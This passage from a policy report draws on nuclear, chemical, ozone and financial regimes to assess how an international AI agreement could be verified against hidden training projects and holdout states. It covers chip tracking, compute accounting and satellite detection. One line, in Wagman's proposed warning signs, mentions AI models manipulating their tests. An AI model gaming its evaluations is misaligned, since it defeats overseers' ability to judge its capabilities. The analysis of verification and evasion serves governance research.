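Iran stayed in the NPT and hid part of its programme. An exiled opposition group exposed the secret work in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). UN sanctions followed, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit its programme and accept extensive inspections in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, although the IAEA was reporting that Iran was complying. Iran then began to break the limits. An agreement can therefore fail because an enforcer leaves, as well as because a weaker state cheats.

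Iran's case contradicts the claim in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* that the nuclear regime owes its success partly to automatic penalties. The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, over uranium traces at undeclared sites that inspectors had been investigating since 2018. The board then three times put off reporting the breach to the UN Security Council, according to ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026). It voted 23 to three to report Iran in September 2026, with Russia and China among those opposed. Either can veto sanctions, so action is unlikely, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

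The UN and Iran disagree about which rules apply. The UN reimposed its earlier sanctions in 2025, but Iran says the resolution behind them expired on 18 October that year, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* (2026).

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the June 2025 finding, without waiting for the Security Council, and the United States soon joined in. The two countries went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. The strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. In October Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said the agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild any damaged site since June 2025, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés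 à l'AIEA* (2026).

But Iran has not let inspectors back into the bombed sites. Before the attacks it had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for about ten weapons if enriched further. The IAEA believes that more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, but it does not know how much of the total survived. In November it said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The same month, the clerical body that chooses Iran's supreme leader asked the authorities to study leaving the NPT, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire en Iran : l'Assemblée des experts veut examiner une sortie du TNP* (2026).

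The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich uranium, but they also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme and may have strengthened the case in Tehran for a bomb. Earlier strikes had mixed results. Syria never rebuilt the reactor that Israel destroyed in 2007. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that Saddam Hussein began a larger secret programme after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981.

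A strike on an AI data centre could leave a copy of the model intact elsewhere, just as some of Iran's uranium may have survived the strikes on its nuclear sites.

### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 and now has nearly 190 members, but it has no inspectors. The Soviet Union helped to launch it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. Other members suspected a violation, especially after the anthrax release at Sverdlovsk in 1979, but they had no right to inspect Soviet sites. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the work. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

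It is hard to credit the convention with containing the damage. The Soviet Union never used these weapons in a major war, perhaps because its leaders feared retaliation or already had nuclear weapons that served the same purpose. Most of the programme ended when the country collapsed and the money ran out. Other governments did not cause that outcome and could not have relied on it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and a body of inspectors, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In August 2013 a sarin attack in Ghouta, near Damascus, killed about 1,400 people. According to Arab News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, Syria joined the convention that autumn under American and Russian pressure, to avoid airstrikes. International teams then removed or destroyed about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals Syria had declared.

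Syria kept some chemical weapons back. It used sarin again in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and chlorine killed civilians in Douma in 2018. The United States answered both attacks with airstrikes (Flatoff, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026), but the first strikes did not prevent the second attack. In November 2017 Russia vetoed an extension for the investigators assigning blame. OPCW members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, the first time they had punished a member this way (Associated Press, *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026).

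Syria had declared 26 chemical weapons sites, but information given to the OPCW suggested there might be more than 100 others, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. Inspectors doubted the declaration from the start but could not prove it false until rebels had overthrown Bashar al-Assad and a new government let them in. In May 2026 they found more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, sarin ingredients and mixing equipment, according to Abdulghany's *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (2026). Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta. Russia still questioned the findings, according to UN Geneva's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). The OPCW verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, and in November a team found what was probably more production equipment,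 Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

The inspectors still got rid of a large declared stockpile and identified specific gaps in Syria's account, which told others where to look later. The biological convention could do neither. But members of the chemical convention have never used their strongest power, the right to demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice. Although the weapons killed Syrians, other governments could tolerate Syria's cheating because chemical weapons do not spread from person to person.

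### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol, which phases out CFCs and other ozone-depleting chemicals, took effect in 1989. From 1990, members had to stop importing CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and they later banned exports to them too. A country that stayed out would lose customers and suppliers unless it could show that it was following the rules anyway. Every UN member state has now joined.

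In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Scott Barrett gives the Montreal Protocol's trade limits much of the credit for its wide membership. But members also agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for the move away from CFCs, and China and India joined within two years. Substitutes were also becoming available. The threat of lost trade, the aid and the substitutes all appeared within a few years of each other, so it is hard to say how much each contributed.

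Aid also helped end the first serious violation. Russia kept producing CFCs after the 1996 deadline for industrial countries, and smugglers sold large amounts of CFCs in the West. Foreign donors paid to close the Russian factories, which stopped production in 2000.

A later case shows how well monitoring can work. By 2010, reported production of CFC-11, once common in insulating foam, had almost ended. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or 25%, after 2012. Undercover investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found foam companies in several Chinese provinces that admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40–60% of the increase to eastern China.

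Chinese authorities inspected factories and closed illegal producers. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to the level before the increase. Much of what remained was leaking from old foam and refrigerators.

China could not have prevented this discovery by refusing inspections, because the gas drifted to monitoring stations in other countries. The harm was also small compared with what the treaty had already prevented. CFC-11 emissions had peaked at about 350,000 tonnes a year in the late 1980s, so the increase was less than 4% of the peak. Even so, the cheating went on for about five years before scientists reported it. They never found the source of perhaps half the increase, partly because too few stations covered the rest of the world.

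### Coalitions without a universal treaty

Some groups have tried to control dangerous trade without a treaty that every state can join. They resemble the clubs that supporters of AI coalitions have in mind, but use different rewards and penalties.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 countries founded in 1989, sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons. It has 40 members, but more than 200 jurisdictions have promised to follow its standards. It puts countries with serious weaknesses on a "grey list" and the worst cases on a blacklist, which in October 2025 contained North Korea, Iran and Myanmar.

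FATF cannot fine anyone, and banks do most of the punishing because they see customers in listed countries as riskier and more expensive to deal with. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (2021), Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold of the International Monetary Fund studied 89 emerging and developing countries and found that capital inflows fell by an average of 7.6% of GDP after grey-listing. A 2016 study of bank messages by Collin, Cook and Soramäki found a smaller effect, a fall of up to 10% in the number of payments to listed countries. Julia Morse's *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) found that listed countries passed laws against terrorist financing sooner than others.

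These studies measure lost money and new laws, not crimes prevented. FATF's own 2022 review found that 76% of countries had satisfactory rules, up from 36% ten years earlier, but that many did not enforce them well. The lists also have less effect on a state with little legal finance to lose, such as North Korea, which steals cryptocurrency instead. Politics also protects powerful states. FATF suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but had not blacklisted it by October 2025, despite repeated requests from Ukraine.

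The United States launched the Proliferation Security Initiative in 2003 to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction and their parts. More than 100 states have endorsed it, but China and India have not. It arose from an incident in December 2002, when Spanish forces boarded a ship carrying North Korean missiles to Yemen but had to let it go because they had no legal grounds to seize the cargo.

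American officials have often cited the *BBC China* as the great success of the Proliferation Security Initiative. In October 2003 Germany and Italy diverted the ship, which was carrying uranium centrifuge parts to Libya, and two months later Libya gave up its weapons programme. But John Wolf, then a senior American nonproliferation official, later said that the operation was separate from the initiative. Libya had also been negotiating with Britain and the United States for months. Governments keep most other interceptions secret, so outsiders cannot tell how much the initiative has stopped.

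The Australia Group coordinates export controls on chemicals, germs and equipment that could be used to make weapons. It began in 1985, after Iraq used imported chemicals to make poison gas for its war with Iran, and now has 42 countries and the European Union as members. If one member refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before selling the same thing to the same buyer. This makes it harder for the buyer to get the goods from another member, but not from countries outside the group, which include China and Russia. The evidence of its effect is mostly case histories. Iraq, for instance, responded to tighter controls by building plants to make its own ingredients, which took time and money but did not stop it.

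Admitting a rival to a regime can let it block changes to the rules. Russia belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and dual-use technology and decides by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, other members accuse Russia of blocking updates to the arrangement's control lists. If an AI coalition let every member veto changes, its list of controlled chips could soon be outdated.

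### When others could live with holdouts

Four conditions seem to have made partial compliance easier to tolerate:

1. The dangerous activity needed a scarce input that members could control.
2. Violations left signs that outsiders could detect without the violator's help.
3. The harm built up slowly enough for others to respond, or one violation could do only limited damage.
4. Members had a penalty that mattered to the violator, and were willing to use it.

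| Case | Scarce input | Visible violations | Slow or limited harm | Usable penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear | Yes | Partly | Slow to build, catastrophic if used | Against some states |
| Chemical | Partly | Attacks, but not stockpiles | Limited | Weak |
| Biological | No | No | No, if contagious | Weak |
| Training a frontier AI model | Yes, for now | Partly | A matter of months | Against states that need foreign chips |
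| Misusing a downloaded model | No | Often only after an attack | Depends on the attack | Mainly against the attacker |

None of the four past regimes met every condition. The ozone regime did well without a scarce input because others could see the cheating and had years to respond. In the nuclear case, governments had time even when inspectors missed something, because the material was scarce.

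Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium, but their scarcity only limits who can train a frontier model, not who can run one once its weights are published. AI may also weaken the nuclear regime itself. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* warns that AI could reduce the practical know-how needed to design and make a bomb.

Visibility is harder to reproduce for AI. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not what its chips are computing. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors used a neutron detector to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. There is no equivalent test yet for whether an AI system is dangerous. A model running on a private computer also gives off nothing like CFC-11 that a neighbouring country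 could measure.

The biggest difference with AI may be speed. North Korea took 45 months to go from leaving the NPT to testing a bomb. Finke considers a hypothetical AI agreement signed by the NATO countries and China but not by some weaker states. If one of the non-signatories obtained enough chips, it might need only about four months to build a frontier data centre, which is the fastest anyone has built one so far. Finke therefore recommends that a member wanting to leave give at least four months' notice, so that others have time to stay ahead of the outsider. By comparison, the IAEA's board took 15 months just to report Iran to the Security Council after finding it in breach.

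How long violations stay hidden also matters. Scientists reported the extra CFC-11 emissions about five years after they began. Pasechnik defected about 14 years after the biological convention took effect, and the discovery that proved Syria's declaration false came more than 12 years after Syria made it. A government that secretly trained forbidden AI models for five years would probably have finished several generations of them.

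AI coalitions could copy FATF's penalty. If a respected body listed countries that sheltered AI criminals or ignored basic safeguards, cloud companies, chip sellers and insurers might treat customers there as high-risk, as banks do with customers in countries FATF lists. This could work well against smaller countries that rent computing abroad, but not against the two leading AI powers. The records of Iran, Syria and Russia suggest that a powerful state, or one with a powerful ally, can delay or escape collective punishment.

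Judging by these comparisons, states could probably tolerate some holdouts from rules on training new frontier models, provided that the holdouts lack chips and other states watch them closely. Misuse of models that anyone can download looks more like biological weapons, where past regimes fared worst, so governments have to rely more on defences and on deterring individual attackers.

### A small sample, and possibly a lucky one

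The four conditions can each be present or absent, which gives 16 possible combinations, but these lessons come from only four treaties and a few coalitions. Other features may explain the results just as well. For example, CFCs had affordable substitutes, and both superpowers wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. There may be no affordable substitute for frontier AI, and the United States and China do not yet agree on what to prevent.

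Researchers also know mainly about the cheating that was detected. If Soviet defectors had not revealed their country's secret weapons programme, the Biological Weapons Convention might still look like a success. The sample also excludes agreements that governments considered unworkable and never signed, so the signed ones look stronger than agreements in general.

Luck may also explain part of the NPT's apparent success. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since the treaty took effect 56 years ago. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is consistent with an annual risk of up to about 5%. India and Pakistan, both outside the treaty, fought each other in May 2025, and India attacked bases that probably had nuclear roles, according to SIPRI. Both sides then avoided escalation. If they had not, historians probably would not conclude that the world had coped with two states staying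 outside the treaty.

Defenders of partial agreements can argue that the same uncertainty applies to every alternative. An agreement with a few holdouts may have cut the risk substantially, even if much of it remained, while waiting for every state to join would have left all of it. This is a good argument for limiting the number of nuclear-armed states, but it doesn't show that the same number of holdouts would be acceptable in AI, where one state's published model could equip attackers everywhere.

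### What would settle the question

Researchers could test the four conditions on a larger set of agreements. Finke cites a dataset of 86 agreements that already records the notice members must give before leaving. One team could score each agreement on scarcity, visibility, speed of harm and penalties without knowing how it turned out. Another could record violations, how long they stayed hidden and how much damage they did. If agreements with easily detected violations did no better than the others, the lesson usually drawn from the ozone case would be much weaker.

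Syria's new government has given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents on the old chemical programme. These are unusually direct evidence, and might show whether Assad's officials hid fewer weapons because they feared inspectors, and whether the American airstrikes changed their plans. In Iran, the return of inspectors would help to establish what military strikes achieved there. The strikes would look much more successful if inspectors found all 440.9 kilograms of uranium still sealed in damaged sites than if some had gone to a secret plant.

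For AI, the most useful figure would be how long a holdout would need to build a dangerous capability, compared with how long others would need to detect and stop it. Governments could estimate this by having one team plan a hidden training project, with realistic limits on chips and power, while another team looked for it using only the information that foreign governments would have. If the project took four months and the search took a year, even one capable holdout could build the capability before others could stop it.

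## Can compliance be checked when trust is low and some states stay outside?

Governments can stop a secret AI project only if they find it in time. To enforce an agreement on AI, they would need to know where the advanced chips are, whether anyone is using them for forbidden training, and whether the models in use are the ones that passed the required tests. Inspectors could check these things in countries that had joined, but other governments would have to rely on satellite images, spies and sales records to monitor countries that stayed out. A criminal running a downloaded model on a few chips would probably escape both.

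A government's own assurances are not enough to show that it is complying. The EU, the United States and China already have rules or initiatives under which AI developers report on their own systems, but according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), this does not replace outside checks. Compliance is also harder to prove than a violation, which inspectors can establish by finding a single hidden cluster of chips. Even after searching a hundred ordinary warehouses, they cannot rule out a hidden cluster in the next one.

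### Six ways to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six methods for checking rules on large-scale computing, meaning thousands of chips running for months. They think each method could verify compliance by itself if fully developed.

| Method | What it could detect | Readiness | What a rival might learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Work that differs from what the operator declared | Basic versions are common, but a state could probably get around them | Potentially a great deal, unless the analysis stays confidential |
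| Devices that tap the network between chips | Data traffic that does not fit the declared work | Needs development, but some versions could fit existing chips | Models and data, if the device leaks |
| Sensors such as power meters | More computing than the declared work requires | Needs development | Little from the meter, more from repeating the work to check it |
| Whistleblowers | Anything an insider knows about | Could start soon | The violation, and perhaps other secrets |
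| Staff interviews | Accounts that contradict each other | Could start soon | Whatever the staff reveal |
| National intelligence | Any kind of violation | Already in use | Whatever the spies obtain |

The methods that governments could use soonest are the ones whose reliability is hardest to estimate. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are, and interviews depend on how well those people lie. Chip-based methods could eventually have much smaller margins of error, but engineers haven't yet built most of them or tested them against a state determined to evade them.

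*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says that inspections of data centres could begin at once. Inspectors would count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. This would show a rival how many chips a country has and where they are. A less intrusive option is a chip that answers signals from servers in known places. The delay in its answers shows roughly where it is, though an owner who tampered with the chip might be able to fake the answers.

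Inspectors who know where a chip is still need to find out what it is being used for. They could use compute accounting, in which a data centre records its work and inspectors check that the record accounts for nearly all of its chips' time. They might repeat a sample of the work at a site both countries trust and compare the results.

Inspectors need an almost complete record of a data centre's work. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which provide 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm 95% of that work, 720,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume in the MIRI draft treaty, a run at the treaty's upper limit of 10²⁴ operations takes about 270,000 chip-hours. The unexplained time would be enough for two banned runs. To rule out one, inspectors would have to account for more than 98% of the month's chip-hours.

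Another approach is to make large training runs impractical. Scher and Thiergart suggest putting chips in groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run models for users but could not efficiently train a large model together. This would probably need only small changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code, so it is one of the more attractive options for rivals with secrets to protect.

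Inspectors could test a model on secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved, then confirm that the company is using the same model. Current chips may not be secure enough for this if a government helps the company cheat. Another weakness is that inspectors can confirm a model's score without knowing how well the test measures danger.

### Devices that both sides could trust

Chinese and American officials have an obvious reason to distrust a monitoring device designed in the other's country. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how to overcome this distrust for a small processor that would sit beside an AI chip in a sealed case and record or limit what the chip does. The two countries could design the processor together and justify every choice to each other. If they couldn't cooperate that closely,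 each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results.

Inspectors would also test a random sample of finished devices, because someone might have altered some of them in the factory. If they test one in a thousand, the chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered devices is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63%. With 3,000 altered devices it is 95%, but with only one it is 0.1%. Sampling therefore works better against a secret training project, which needs many chips, than against the theft of a model, which might take only one altered device.

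Researchers disagree about how soon these verification methods could be ready. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought that most needed years of research, though one version of the sealed processor might take less than two. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Ben Harack and colleagues at Oxford conclude that governments could verify compliance with rules on data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives one to two years for developing the technology to monitor data centres, but its author has recommended grants to groups working on it. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, one of those groups, still lists network taps, power monitors and a way to prove that a chip's memory has been wiped among the things that various schemes need.

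Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to checking compliance. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising one plan, say the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion and the plan would add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

### What the methods catch together

If each of the six methods has a 30% chance of catching a violation within a year, and they work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.7⁶, or about 12%. Six mediocre methods can therefore make a fairly good system, with an 88% chance of catching the violation.

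Shared blind spots reduce this figure. Suppose that a quarter of violations are undetectable by any method, and that each method catches 40% of the rest. Each method still catches 30% of all violations, but together they catch only 72%. If half of violations are undetectable and each method catches 60% of the other half, the combined figure falls to 50%.

Inspectors are most likely to miss a hidden data centre, because power meters and network taps only work where someone has installed them. Until inspectors have registered nearly every chip, they would therefore depend mostly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Together these three would catch 66% of violations, but they may fail together, since a government that chooses loyal staff for a secret project makes all three less effective.

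Using more methods also produces more false alarms. If each method wrongly reports a violation in 2% of the years in which a state complies, the chance of at least one false alarm in a compliant year is 11%. Governments could wait for two methods to agree, which would cut that chance to about 0.6%, but they would catch only 58% of real violations. A sensible compromise would be to treat one alarm as grounds for an inspection and require more evidence for a penalty.

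### How soon governments need to know

Detecting cheating is of little use if the cheating state already has a decisive lead, because it may then be able to ignore any penalty. According to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*, the best Chinese models are about six and a half months behind the best American ones. Suppose that every other developer pauses and that a lead equal to a year of ordinary progress would be decisive. A secret American project would need five and a half more months of progress to gain that lead over China, while a secret Chinese project would need eighteen and a half to gain it over the United States.

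| Speed of the secret project, compared with ordinary progress | Time for the United States to gain a one-year lead | Time for China to gain a one-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5.5 months | 18.5 months |
| Half speed | 11 months | 37 months |
| Quarter speed | 22 months | 74 months |

On these assumptions, detecting cheating by the leader is more urgent, although much of the American debate is about cheating by China. A secret project would probably have fewer chips and so move more slowly, which would give inspectors more time. But AI that automates research could reduce every figure in the table.

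If the six methods catch 88% of violations in a year, and are equally likely to do so at any time, they catch about 51% within four months. For an American project at quarter speed, they would have 22 months and would catch 98%. But governments also need time to respond. The IAEA board found Iran in breach in June 2025 and voted to report it to the Security Council in September 2026, 15 months later. If governments took that long to respond, inspectors would have to find the project within seven months, and their chance of catching it would fall to about 71%.

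Nobody has settled how large a lead would be safe. Dario Amodei has argued that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that don't slow down will overtake them. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States needs to be and getting no clear answer. Without a clear answer, negotiators can't say how quickly an inspection system has to work.

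Inspectors may need to detect a violation much earlier to prevent misuse than to stop one developer from getting ahead. A secretly trained model that could help someone make a biological weapon becomes dangerous as soon as a thief copies it, even if its owner is still far behind its rivals.

### How large a hidden project could grow

Researchers often measure computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips needed to match it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate how well outsiders could find data centres of different sizes if nobody tried to hide them. The last column uses the speed assumed for the draft treaty.

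| Size in H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite image might show | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on an unusually small building | 27 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or hotel | 11 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 16 weeks |

In the study behind these estimates, a program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies may do better, but a state hiding a data centre would try to disguise it. Koopmanschap and Barten think disguised sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents are possible, though difficult to hide at the upper end of that range.

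A very strict limit on training is therefore hard to verify. A site with 1,000 chips, which could be mistaken for a hospital from above, could exceed the MIRI limit in less than two weeks. Other proposals would ban only runs above 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ operations, which would take the same site about 16 weeks and 31 years respectively. But better training methods keep reducing the computation needed to train a dangerous model, so a limit that is easy to check today may soon be too high to prevent such a model.

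The chips might be easier to trace than the buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, and Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators to trace many of the others, but think about a million could remain unaccounted for.

AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a 2026 scenario in which a US-Chinese deal delays superintelligence until 2040, is more optimistic. It estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, leaving about 300,000 unaccounted for. It also estimates that a well-run Chinese effort, starting a year before the deal, could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing without giving Washington unambiguous evidence. In the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, a reader quotes this 80% range along with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents.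 A reply notes that the median ignores the chance of detection. The median also assumes a future with far more chips, since 1.5 million is about 7% of the total at the end of 2025, well above 1.4%.

That total was about 22 million H100-equivalents, so the range would be roughly 22,000 to 310,000 of them. Even the lower figure is within the 10,000 to 100,000 chips that Barnett says a frontier training run may need.

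The range may be too low. Epoch AI's central estimate of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is about 3% of the world total, more than twice the top of the range. The comparison is inexact because the smuggled chips went to many buyers and the AI Futures Project assumes that the United States enforces its rules competently. But the range depends heavily on that assumption. The AI Futures Project describes its work on covert projects as a best guess and says its team had different intuitions.

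These estimates concern the size of a secret project, not how long it could stay hidden. Past weapons programmes stayed hidden for years, but AI projects leave different traces because they use a lot of electricity and need scarce chips and researchers. Barnett notes that few people can advance frontier AI, so a government that recruited many of the best for a secret project might struggle to hide their absence. This would be less of a problem if AI did most of the research.

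The AI Futures Project would limit progress in training methods more tightly than growth in computing, because a secret project can copy published methods but not chips. But research is harder to check than hardware. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to check research, including some for finding secret projects and others for monitoring organisations that have declared their work.

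### States that stay outside

A state that stays outside an agreement can refuse every inspection, but it usually still has to buy its chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and only three companies make the special memory they need. Governments could track each new chip from the factory to a registered data centre and refuse to sell to countries that do not allow this. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would work for now. These controls would limit how many chips a holdout could add, but would not show what it was doing with the chips it already had.

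Intelligence agencies can find out more, but often not enough to prove a violation. In February 2026, Fortune's *How one AI company is helping businesses navigate Trump's new tariff chaos* described a report, citing an American official, that the US government believed DeepSeek had filled a data centre in Inner Mongolia with banned Nvidia chips and used such chips to train a model. American officials apparently knew the region and the type of chip, but were unsure how DeepSeek had obtained them. Outside monitoring can therefore work well against a large site but leave gaps in the evidence that prosecutors would need.

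Estimates of China's total computing power also vary widely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs to know who is renting chips from cloud companies, since a country can use computing power located abroad. The think tank CNAS has recommended making chip smuggling a top priority for American intelligence and creating a whistleblower programme. These measures could produce evidence about a state outside the agreement without its consent, because smugglers and cloud companies often operate in other countries.

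### Private misuse inside a member state

A treaty inspector looks for large computing projects, but someone who uses a model to plan a cyberattack may need only a few chips or an ordinary account. Baker and colleagues leave small-scale computing out of their system to avoid intruding on ordinary users, and Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing. So a country could pass every inspection while criminals inside it misused AI.

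Verification can still reduce misuse by checking what developers do before a model is widely released. In one of Baker and colleagues' examples, states agree that developers must test each frontier model for its ability to help people obtain weapons of mass destruction, and fix any serious problem before releasing the model widely. Inspectors could check that the developer had tested the model it released. After that, preventing misuse would be up to the company and the national police.

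Neither the American nor the Chinese government currently gets enough information from its own companies to give the other good warnings about AI misuse. The American centre that tests AI models has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, according to *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian newspaper *Delo*. In China, several agencies share responsibility for AI, and many of the best technical experts work at institutes that have no power to demand access to companies' models or records. An agreement to exchange warnings would achieve little until both governments fixed these problems.

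### Verification without trust

On 24 November 2026, twelve researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a joint US-Chinese paper on how the two countries might check each other's promises (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper draws on earlier US-Chinese cooperation and recommends turning broad goals into specific, checkable claims. For example, "this model is safe" is too vague, but an inspector could check that a company ran a particular test on it.

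Shih and colleagues divide verification methods into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based, and expect them to complement one another. They do not claim that the technology is ready. Their most practical suggestion is that the two countries research verification that both can trust. This research could begin before a treaty and would let each side look for weaknesses in the tools before depending on them.

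This approach has some support in both countries. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University in Beijing argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that developers could keep records that reveal any tampering and use cryptography to prove what a model did without exposing its weights or training data. In the United States, Fist, Khan and colleagues call for faster development of verification technology in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, even though they are not certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. They reason that governments will not be able to choose a verified agreement later unless someone develops the tools now.

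Official progress has been slower. Before the Shenzhen summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing ways to test advanced systems, but their channel for reporting incidents was not yet operating, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* forecasts that a mix of technical and political channels will emerge, rather than a single arms-control treaty, and that this will take at least one to two years.

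Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning signs and how to respond to them. The signs might include AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying harder to manipulate their tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. Developers would then have to slow or pause specified work before a model gained the dangerous ability. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible, but thinks it is enough if cheating is easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, to make complying the better choice.

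This is a good reply to people who say an agreement is hopeless because the US and China distrust each other. But some warning signs are harder to check than others. Inspectors can count chips, but estimating the share of research that AI does takes judgement, and the evidence is mainly in a company's private records. A pact that relied on the harder signs would lead to many disputes about whether anyone had reached the point where they had to stop.

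### How verification helps deterrence

A threat works better when the state making it can tell whether someone has crossed the line. In the earlier example of a race between rivals, about two alarms in three were false. If inspections cut the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, only about one alarm in six would be false. A government could then act on an alarm with more confidence, and an innocent rival would have less reason to fear an attack.

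Detection may still be too weak for a mild penalty to work. In the earlier example of a coalition whose only punishment was expulsion, members had to catch and expel more than 95% of cheaters to make compliance worthwhile. Six independent methods that together caught 88% would not be enough, even if members expelled every cheater they caught. The coalition would need a larger penalty or more valuable membership benefits.

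Inspections also show each government where its rival's data centres are, which makes them easier to attack. Some governments would see that as a reason to refuse inspections. The AI Futures Project sees it as an advantage, because its plan deliberately leaves each side able to destroy the other's computing power if the deal collapses. Verification and deterrence would then depend on each other, and a state that stopped admitting inspectors would immediately look more threatening.

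### What would settle the question

The most useful first step would be a trial in one data centre that both American and Chinese engineers could examine. Each side would try to run forbidden work there without the other noticing, and to steal secrets through the monitoring devices. The organisers should publish how many violations the devices missed, how many false alarms they raised and how much information leaked. Both governments would probably reject a device that caught every violation but exposed a company's models.

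A willing country could also count its chips by comparing manufacturers' sales records with what inspectors find in data centres and investigating every difference. If a serious effort accounted for only 95% of the country's chips, the AI Futures Project's estimate of 98.5% would look too optimistic for less willing countries.

Researchers could test whether the methods share blind spots by staging 100 violations of different kinds and trying all six methods on each. If each method caught 30 and the methods worked independently, about 12 violations would escape them all. If 40 escaped, governments would learn more from studying those 40 than from improving detection of the violations the methods already caught.
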